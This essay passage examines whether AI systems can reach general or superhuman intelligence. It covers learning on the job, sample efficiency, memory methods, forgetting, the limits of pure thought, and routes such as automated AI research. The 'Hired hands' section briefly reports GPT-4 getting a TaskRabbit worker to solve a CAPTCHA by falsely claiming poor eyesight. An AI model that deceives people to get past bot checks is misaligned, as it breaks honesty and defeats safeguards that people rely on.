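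Patel made the argument in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help him write essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. A model could also improve within a session. Its suggestions for an essay were bad and became useful only after Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs. But when the session ended, it lost what it had learned about his taste.

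He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played either. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a language model is not a beginner at editing text. It is more like an experienced saxophonist, who could do a lot with a page of notes about a new band. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that simple further training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problem. He thought the models of 2025 failed in most useful tasks for other reasons, such as getting confused.

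Greenblatt added that AI systems tend to be worse at learning on the job than at the quick problem-solving that IQ tests measure, although the two abilities are correlated in people.

### Fast learners and frozen skills

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, compared two students of competitive programming in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

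The second student has better sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per example. Sutskever found evolution a plausible explanation for people's sample efficiency in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years, but not in mathematics or programming. He concluded that people probably have a better general method of learning.

Estimates of how much more efficiently people learn than AI differ enormously. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025, compares people with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the war game StarCraft II. After studying human games, AlphaStar needed 60,000 years' worth of play against itself to reach the top league. The post assumes, very generously to AlphaStar, that a human professional needs 23 years, which means people learn the game over 2,500 times as fast. The gap is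 wider for language. A child encounters roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or over 100,000 times as many words. Patel has estimated that models are a millionth as sample-efficient during training as a person.

Much like Chollet, the post equates general intelligence with learning quickly, so a large stock of skills frozen after training doesn't qualify. A StarCraft professional who meets an unfamiliar tactic may lose a few games but will then adapt, which AlphaStar couldn't do. Some top players suspected that its win rate stopped rising because the league was small enough for them to play it repeatedly and learn its weaknesses.

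These ratios compare an adult's practice with training that starts from almost nothing, so they exaggerate how slowly a finished model learns. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly all levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games. A model with frozen settings can therefore adapt quickly within a session, but it needs some way to keep what it has learned.

### Ways of keeping what a session taught

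The simplest way for a model to learn on the job is to leave everything in its context window, the text it can consider at once. The model keeps every word exactly, along with the internal numbers it has computed for that word. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared this to working memory. He compared what a model retains in its weights (the numerical settings that training adjusts) to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago.

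Patel worked out the difference for a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. If each weight takes up 16 bits, the model has this much room for each token of its training text:

$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 16}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.07 \text{ bits}$$

Each token in the context window takes up 320 kilobytes, about 35 million times as much space as the model's weights have for each token of training data. This ratio overstates how much more the model remembers from its context, because a token is one of about 128,000 possibilities and so carries at most 17 bits of information. The rest of the space holds the results of the model's own processing.

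Processing a long context takes a lot of computation. In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so $n$ tokens require $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, and doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the hope that longer windows will make other kinds of learning unnecessary. If employees take six months to become useful, perhaps those six months could fit in the window. Someone who read full-time for six months would get through about 15 million words, or 20 million tokens. That is 20 times as long as a million-token window and would take about 400 times as many comparisons.

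Newer designs reduce the computation by comparing each token with only some of the others. But a model may still use a long context poorly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel that a model may perform worse if developers train it on short contexts and then run it on long ones. A reader who had worked on the problem for almost three years wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that the first few examples help a lot but later ones add little.

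A cheaper method is for the model to write notes and reread them next time, but anything it leaves out is lost. Patel found that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because its summary left out the reason for it. The model can also record a mistaken rule. In one test, a model was playing a game about combining ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, it noted that it should avoid many others, including one that would have worked.

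With retrieval, the system stores complete records outside the model and searches them when needed. Typically, software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages closest in meaning to the current question and copies them into the context window. Storage is cheap and the records are not lost, but the model benefits only from what the search finds. A nurse who senses that a patient is deteriorating draws on hundreds of earlier patients at once, and she may not know which of them this one resembles. Hendrycks and colleagues gave no credit for workarounds such as retrieval when they scored GPT-5 at 0% for memory storage.

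Further training changes a model's weights. It can turn thousands of experiences into a skill that takes up no room in the context window and need not be put into words. But the exact details mostly disappear, and developers have to pay for the computing, collect enough examples and check that the new version still behaves well. Karpathy thinks something similar happens when people sleep, as the brain distils the day's events into lasting changes. Language models have no such phase. He suggested giving each user a small set of extra weights instead of retraining the whole model.

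### Why new learning can erase old

Further training can also damage what a model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and gives the answer $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. It has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$. It must now learn to answer 3 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Only $w_1$ affects this answer, so training raises $w_1$ to 3. The network now gets the new question right, but it answers the old one with 4 instead of 2.

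Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers. Training doesn't find them because it reduces the error only on the examples it is given. Developers can mix old examples with the new ones, which works but takes more computing and requires them to keep the old data. They can also freeze most of the weights, which limits both how much the model forgets and how much it can learn.

*Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI publication Transformer, contrasts this with the human brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes gradually. It describes the forgetting in artificial networks as sudden and complete. That overstates the problem in current practice, since developers routinely train language models in several stages without wiping out the results of earlier ones. But they do so with large, carefully chosen sets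 of examples, not with the unselected events of a day's work.

### Learning from consequences

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want AI systems to rely much less on human records. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitating people produces competence at many tasks, but argue that it probably can't produce superhuman ability across many important subjects, because the records don't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world.

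Silver and Sutton therefore expect future systems to learn mainly from long streams of their own actions, with rewards that come from the results. If a doctor scores a machine's health advice before anyone has tried it, the machine can't discover advice that is better than the doctor realises. A reward based on the user's sleep, activity and resting heart rate wouldn't have this limit. Their main example of success is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

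This argument is more relevant to superintelligence than to AGI, which only has to match people. It also isn't an argument for learning on the job, since a laboratory could give a system an enormous amount of experience during training and then stop it from learning further.

Many jobs don't provide rewards as quickly as a proof checker. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the change to the weights $\theta$ after an attempt is proportional to:

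$$R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the system gave to its action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change in the weights that would raise the logarithm of this probability fastest. The final score $R$ is the same for every step, so a successful attempt reinforces the wrong turns along with the good decisions, which Karpathy calls "sucking supervision through a straw".

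Much of this noise averages out over hundreds of attempts at the same problem. That is practical for programming, where a thousand copies of a model can start from identical copies of the code, but a foreman can't keep rebuilding the same foundation. Patel points out in a later essay that nobody can rerun an election or a company's founding a thousand times to see which decision mattered, and that the result may take years to arrive.

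One remedy is a value function, $V$, which predicts the final score from the situation so far. The system can then judge a step by how much it changes the prediction, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, without waiting for the end. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks people have a very reliable value function, which is why a teenager can sense how badly they are driving and become fairly good in about ten hours. AlphaZero learned its value function from millions of finished games, but a system learning to run a hospital or a company doesn't have millions of completed examples to learn from.

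Greenblatt thinks people learn at work in much this way, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He says AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each judgement, but he thinks these differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking.

Silver and Sutton suggest that a separate network could select and combine measurable signals to suit the user's goal, then adjust its choices when the user is dissatisfied. In *Experience Is More Than Reward*, the blogger barisdeniz objects that they don't explain which signals should count or which should take priority when two conflict. An AI system rewarded for short hospital stays, for example, could learn to send patients home too early, and the mistake might become clear only after weeks of readmissions.

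### How well current systems learn

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with people. It uses 20 text games whose rules no player could know in advance. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while working hard does not. Players had five rounds of each game, or ten if it was difficult. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the software around them let them carry information between rounds. Scores in the table are on a common scale for all the games, and the gain is the average score in the last few rounds minus the average in the first few.

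| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five humans | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra beat the top five humans on all three measures, even though Li and colleagues selected those people for their high scores. Li and colleagues emphasise that the top humans reached higher scores than any model, but this is true only of the very top. These results make it hard to argue that language models can't learn from a handful of experiences.

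The models did show some weaknesses. They often stuck with a strategy that partly worked, while people tried more varied ones. Some models learned more slowly when the characters or layout changed, even though the rules stayed the same. In a game about a haunted inn, one model worked out which rooms were safe for which guests but didn't plan ahead, and left a later guest with nowhere to sleep.

The way a model stored its experience made a large difference to its score. Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4 points when it received complete records of earlier rounds, and 21.3 when it could also decide when to review them and run calculations. When it carried nothing over, its score fell by 5.1. For another model, Kimi K3, complete records worked better than several elaborate methods of extracting lessons. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, likewise found that leaving past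 experience in the context beat specialised memory systems. But with Opus 5, one of the elaborate methods outscored complete records, so complete records aren't always best.

Results on professional work look worse. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which more than 50 specialists helped build, tests systems on tasks with five levels each. A system must pass each level to reach the next, and later levels depend on experience from earlier ones. The best system passed 47.7% of levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks.

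These figures don't necessarily mean that the system failed to learn. If it had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached, it would finish all five about 24% of the time and clear about 46% of levels, which is close to the actual result. The scores could reflect ordinary unreliability, which lowers them much more when the system has to pass five levels in a row. Isolating the effect of learning would require comparing the system with a copy that reached the same level without the earlier experience.

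### What companies have released

According to Transformer, Anthropic's Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. By early October 2026, no leading laboratory appeared to have announced a general-purpose model whose weights change as each user works with it. Chatbots that remember their users do it mainly with notes and retrieval.

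Some companies regularly retrain their models on records of their use. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) reports that the companies behind some programming tools record how users correct the generated code and use those corrections to release improved versions frequently. Trajectory, a start-up that raised $15 million, wants to do the same in other fields. One of its first customers makes customer-service assistants, which Trajectory retrains on cases they had to hand over to a person. This is continual learning in slow steps, and it is easiest where failures are clearly recorded, such as when a call is transferred to a human.

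### Pooling the experience of many copies

Slow learning by each copy may not matter if developers can pool what enough copies have learned. Patel himself argues that one system could learn every job at once this way, and that it might become superintelligent in effect without a better algorithm. Sutskever similarly imagines a superintelligence that starts out like a gifted, eager 15-year-old who knows little, and then learns to be a doctor or a programmer by going out and working.

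How much pooling could compensate depends heavily on the gap in sample efficiency. A million copies working eight-hour days would collect about 4,000 working years of experience every day. If a person learns 2,500 times as much from each hour as a copy does, the copies would gain the equivalent of about 19 months of one person's experience each day. If the ratio is a million, they would gain only eight hours' worth, the same as a single employee. Both figures assume that the copies' experiences don't repeat one another and that developers can combine them without loss. Greenblatt adds that more efficient learning may need so much computing power that progress would be slower than Patel imagines.

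The developers would also need permission to use the experience. A company that had taught an AI system its negotiating tactics would not want a rival's copy of the system to use them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised that by default they will not train on business customers' data. One of Patel's readers objected to letting ChatGPT go through his email because the people who wrote to him expected confidentiality. According to the post on frozen skills, recordings of psychotherapy are so scarce, mainly for privacy reasons, that even human trainees have trouble learning from them.

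Trajectory adapts open models to each client. Having a separate model for each client makes it easier to keep one client's secrets from another, but it also loses much of the benefit of pooling what the models learn. The loss is small for purely local knowledge, such as which doctor never answers his pager, because it is useless elsewhere and fits easily into a note. The loss is much greater for the ability to recognise a deteriorating patient, which would be useful in every hospital.

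## What thinking can achieve without new experiments

For the abilities that IQ-type tests sample to be enough, they must suffice for superintelligence as well as AGI. Even if they could bring a machine to the human level, increasing them tenfold might not produce ten times the results.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he attacked a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out how artificial proteins fold within hours, orders some from laboratories by email, and has the beginnings of advanced nanotechnology two days later.

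Kelly replied that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every paper on the subject, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Someone has to do the experiments, which can go no faster than the cells' metabolism allows. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the real process, but people must check it against that process, which takes time. Kelly expected a superhuman AI to speed up science, though not overnight.

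Part of the scenario has since come true. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. But it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century, and nobody has yet built the nanotechnology in the scenario.

Kelly also argued, in The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, that IQ is overrated in science because imaginative or persistent people often succeed where the smartest don't. This point is weaker against machines, which don't get discouraged. Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions about superhuman AI that he said lacked evidence, including that intelligence can expand without limit.

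Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" made a broader case against an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly smarter than people designs a smarter one, which designs a smarter one still. Chollet objected that intelligence is part of a larger system, so nobody can make a brain in a jar arbitrarily intelligent. He thought that children who grow up outside human culture never develop human intelligence. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems, and concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Yudkowsky, goes through these arguments.

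Yudkowsky has a good answer to the theorem. Suppose a coin has landed heads $M$ times and tails $N$ times. If every possible bias was equally likely to begin with, the chance of heads on the next toss is:

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, this comes to 5/6. The rule works well for a coin with any fixed bias, even if we don't know the bias in advance. It would be useless in a world where all sequences of heads and tails were equally likely, since even a thousand heads in a row wouldn't help predict the next toss. The theorem gives such patternless worlds full weight, but our world has patterns, so some learners are more general than others in it.

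On culture, Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, which taught itself Go in three days without any human games. He added that human civilisation taught itself too, since "we didn't learn from aliens". But a program can play itself at Go millions of times for the price of electricity, while humanity learned partly through real failures, such as shipwrecks and failed harvests.

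*The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, collects evidence of how much people owe to this slow trial and error. Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and began making flour from nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people there ate. They left out some of the steps local people used to make it safe, and wasted away while eating plenty of it. Henrich argues that no one had to understand those steps. People kept what worked, generation after generation, much as the laser builders kept the capacitor where others had put it.

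Henrich also cites a comparison of apes with two-year-old children. The children were much better at learning from others, but did only about as well as chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantity and cause. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. They note that human intelligence has not changed much, which suggests that techne accounts for most of the growth in human power.

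Language models learn many of the results of this trial and error from text, but not the results of trials that nobody has run.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* is the best-known argument that thinking could replace most of those trials. In the story, the average IQ is 140, and the stars begin to flicker at about one bit per second. The flickering stops after seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, which turn out to be a picture. Physicists study this single frame for ten years before the next one arrives. By the third frame, they have a good theory of the physics of another universe, whose inhabitants sent the message.

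Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of what he saw. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be directly considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might not be the favourite theory. Yudkowsky accepts that inference has a limit, because one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But four million halvings would leave very few possibilities, so he thinks the limit is far beyond anything people have achieved.

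The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the apple example in detail. Two frames might be enough to infer that objects are solid and three-dimensional, because markings near the middle of a turning apple move further across the picture than those near its edge. After that, each frame adds less. A picture can contain millions of bits of information, almost none of which bear on gravity.

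A little algebra shows how far three frames go. An apple falling with constant acceleration $g$ has the height

$$y = y_0 + vt - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$$

at time $t$, where $y_0$ is its starting height and $v$ its starting speed. Those are three unknowns, so some curve of this kind fits any three heights exactly. The fourth frame is the first that could show the acceleration isn't constant.

Under Newton's law, gravity also weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, so it grows stronger by about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre. If it weakened with the cube of the distance, it would grow stronger by nearly five parts in ten million. A webcam could not distinguish these changes from each other or from constant gravity. The footage could also come from a camera in an accelerating spaceship, as titotal notes.

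Two apples falling side by side even seem to count against Newton, because they don't visibly move towards each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the attraction is:

$$F = \frac{6.67 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12} \text{ newtons}$$

A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard as the gravity of a small object nearby pulls on it. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but nobody could do his experiment by accident, since it needed heavy lead balls, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal's own pictures of an apple and some grass illustrate the difficulty of inferring the law of gravity from images, because they are computer graphics made with software that contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

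A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that titotal attacks a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. A mind that worked through every short mathematical law would eventually reach general relativity, so the theory could be "under consideration" after three frames. That may be literally true, but the mind would have a long list of laws and no way to choose between them. A more useful standard is titotal's, which is whether the mind could do anything with what it had learned.

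The story supports him on this point. The best minds on Earth can't decide between two theories of the first frame until the second frame eliminates one. Later, the humans read the aliens' physics papers and learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. That is a more realistic picture of a superintelligence, which would start with our papers rather than with an apple. titotal agrees that, given the same experiments, an AI could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did.

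### Knowing more and reasoning better

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who writes about the future of AI, distinguishes two ways a machine could be superhuman. One imaginary system reasons about as well as current language models but knows everything people would discover in the next few hundred years, so it would be very useful straight away. Another would score 300 on an IQ test, if such a score meant anything, but knows only what people knew in the year 600. It would be brilliant at thinking through a plan but wouldn't know about bacteria or electricity.

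The two abilities strengthen each other, because reasoning produces discoveries and a system that stores them can build on them in later reasoning. Cotton-Barratt thinks this loop could transform the world without strongly superhuman reasoning. So someone could accept everything Kelly says about thinkism and still expect a superintelligence of the first kind, though it could gather knowledge only as fast as its experiments allowed.

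Some of that knowledge may already be in print, spread across papers that nobody has connected. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of papers described the blood changes in Raynaud's disease, which makes the fingers go cold and numb, while a separate set reported that fish oil had the opposite effects. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support.

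Language models are well suited to this work. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 found existing solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems were still listed as open because the mathematician who kept the list had missed those solutions. The search was useful, even though OpenAI researchers wrongly announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself.

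Finding a forgotten paper takes less insight than seeing old data in a new way, as Einstein did. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of the second ability in a small OpenAI model. The model had to pick which of two theories was the real reinterpretation of the evidence in three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. It was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% with disguised ones, when guessing would give 50%. Relativity was an exception, probably because the model recognised the formula. The model's apparent insight was therefore mostly memory, but 60 trials on one small model give only a hint of what the leading systems of late 2026 can do.

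### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei has proposed a more general way to think about the question. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his comparison with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from extra pilots once it has run out of planes. He suggests that we ask in the same way about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a bit more intelligence helps with a given task, and what else becomes the limit when intelligence is plentiful. The website *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* summarises the five limits he names:

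- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need new data, which nobody can produce instantly.
- Some systems are too complex to predict.
- People may resist a change, or a process may have to include them.
- The laws of physics rule some things out.

Chaotic systems such as the weather illustrate the third limit, because small measurement errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days, since ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. A superintelligence might find patterns in the chaos that we have missed, but as AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues, it couldn't recover the information that chaos makes unpredictable.

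Chollet has since suggested that intelligence has a ceiling. In posts quoted by Asia Times, he calls intelligence a conversion ratio and compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. A ceiling fits his definition of intelligence as learning efficiency, because nobody can learn more from an experience than it contains. But people may be far from that ceiling, and Chollet accepts that machines will have other advantages, such as speed.

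Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out in the 1960s, turns the argument about bottlenecks into numbers. If thinking takes up a share $p$ of a project and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

When thinking becomes instant, $p/s$ falls to zero and only the time for the rest of the work remains. The table shows the effect on two ten-year projects. Its last row also assumes that better thinking makes half the experiments unnecessary, and that all the time not spent thinking goes to experiments.

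| | Thinking takes 20% of the time | Thinking takes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 years | 10 years |
| Thinking is ten times as fast | 8.2 years | 2.8 years |
| Thinking is instant | 8 years | 2 years |
| Thinking is instant and half the experiments are unnecessary | 4 years | 1 year |

With instant thinking, the first project runs 1.25 times as fast and the second five times as fast. Thinking ten times as fast achieves most of that gain, and instant thinking adds little more. Avoiding half the experiments speeds up the first project far more than any increase in the speed of thought.

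Despite the limits he listed, Amodei predicted in the same 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup would require better thinking to remove at least 90% of the time that research now takes. He argued that progress depends on a small number of major discoveries, which more and better researchers could make much sooner. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists noticed in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn into a tool for editing genes.

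Some of those 25 years were certainly lost because people failed to see what was possible. But nobody had shown that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses until experiments in 2007, so a genius in 1990 would have had to get those experiments done first.

### How many experiments better thinking can save

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds cures a disease in mice, and each test takes a year. A researcher who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. A cleverer researcher numbers the compounds in binary, using ten digits, and tests ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If only the first and fourth mixtures work, the cure is the compound whose first and fourth digits are 1 and whose other digits are 0.

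Ten tests have replaced 500, and they can all run at the same time, so the search takes one year. But if the compounds all seem equally promising, no amount of intelligence could reliably find the cure with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because each test rules out at most half of the possibilities on average. Intelligence also couldn't make the mice respond in less than a year. Real compounds interfere with one another, and tests give wrong answers. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of tests further by showing that most of the 1,000 compounds are hopeless, which is one reason a machine that has read very widely would be useful.

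In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research agency ARIA tested how well language models choose experiments. It built five simulated worlds, each with about five laws that don't hold on Earth, and gave the models instruments to investigate them. Because the laws were invented, the models couldn't recall them from training. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the physics, ecology and genetics worlds, neither found more than three.

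These scores are generous because ARIA counted only the best of three attempts and didn't penalise wrong laws. They are still good evidence that models can discover something new when they are free to experiment. The unevenness of the scores suggests that discovery takes several abilities, not one.

In a second ARIA test, models had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material and lost points for each experiment. Letting them write their own analysis programs, or keep notes on good strategies from earlier attempts, helped surprisingly little. Some programs were useful, but at times the model spent most of its time debugging them. At least for the models of early 2026, more thinking doesn't automatically reduce the number of experiments needed.

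### Mathematics and biology in 2026

Thinking alone is most likely to be enough in mathematics, which needs no physical experiments. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can mark. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They include claimed solutions to several famous problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

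Nobody yet knows how many of the results are correct. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification (Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

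The model also failed to solve most of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, even though it faced no laboratory delays. By the company's own account, thousands remain unsolved. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish those too.

Even if many of the proofs were wrong, the achievement would be remarkable, because a mathematician might hope to settle a few such questions in a career. The results also show how quickly a new bottleneck can appear. In September, the same model had spent about 88 hours on a claimed solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours, so even if the model had produced the solution instantly, the whole job would have gone only about six times as fast.

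After that, people have to read the proofs, at least to check that the formal statement matches the original question. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A faster model can't remove this delay unless it also explains its proofs better, or people stop insisting on understanding them.

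It is also unclear how much of the Navier-Stokes solution came from the model. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

A dispute in biology raises a similar question about credit. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have started from several years of laboratory results, which could make it look much faster than it was. It may still have seen something in the data that the biologists hadn't. One test would be to give Claude only what had been published before the group began its work and ask which experiments it would do first.

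## Whether a narrow set of abilities could be enough

On one view, a machine needs only a few abilities to reach superintelligence or transform the world, as long as it can use them to produce or replace the rest. People can't fly, but some understood engines and wings well enough to build aircraft. Similarly, an AI system that doesn't know how to run a hospital ward might be able to build a system that does, or hire a nurse.

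People who hold this view needn't call a brilliant programmer with no other skills generally intelligent. They are predicting what such a system would lead to, and they have three routes in mind:

- Automated AI research: AI systems design and train better AI systems, which have the missing abilities.
- Specialised services: many systems, each good at one kind of work, together cover nearly all of it.
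- Hired hands: a system without a body pays or persuades people to do what it can't.

### Specialised services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected AI to grow as a collection of services, such as translation and circuit design, rather than as a single mind with its own goals. He called this "Comprehensive AI Services", comprehensive because one of the services is developing new services. Drexler also distinguished learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what they can already do. A translation service needs only competence while in use, since the learning can happen during development.

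Waymo's cars are a good example of such a service, because they drive very safely but can do nothing else. Such a service can take a long time to build. Google's project began in 2009, and the cars still rely on maps and human advisers. If every kind of work took that long, services would take many decades to cover the economy. Drexler proposes automating their development, so the speed of his route is limited by the speed of automated AI research.

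Gaps between the services are another difficulty. A ward could have one service that reads scans and another that checks prescriptions, and neither would notice that a patient looks worse than he did that morning. Somebody has to realise that the ward needs a third service for this. Developers have since narrowed such gaps by training broad language models that can do many jobs, an approach less like the future Drexler described. A collection of services might also transform the economy without being superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, which requires a single intellect.

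### Hired hands

A system that earned money online could pay a foreman to inspect a trench, and it would get the benefit of his experience as well as his physical presence. Human managers do this all the time. The head of a hospital, for example, can't do most of the jobs in it and relies on staff who can.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4, with help from testers, got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve one of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, while people from another company restocked the shelves. Claude found suppliers and had all the physical help it needed, but it lost money through poor judgement. For example, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it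 into discounts.

Later models would probably run the shop better, but the example shows that hiring people removes the need for a body much more than the need for common sense. An employer still has to know whom to trust and what to ask. The beginners in the virology trial had a similar problem when using a model, because they often didn't know what to tell it. A machine could organise human helpers better than any manager, but they would still work at human speed.

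### The case for automated AI research

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a well-known argument on his blog in 2021 that AI narrower than AGI could be enough to make this the most important century in history. He imagined AI that could do everything people now do to advance science and technology, and called it PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement".

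He starts from economic history. For thousands of years, larger populations had more ideas, which increased the food supply and let populations grow further. This loop weakened when greater wealth no longer led families to have more children. AI systems could restart it because people can copy them. More systems would produce more ideas, which would create the wealth to run still more systems.

Automating all of science is not really a narrow achievement, given how much unspoken knowledge it took just to copy a laser. AI research is a smaller target, and the argument for starting there has four premises:

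1. AI research happens on computers.
2. Software can score the results, so AI systems can learn to do the research by trial and error.
3. Coding and reasoning are enough to do it.
4. The better systems that result will acquire tacit and physical skills faster than people could supply them.

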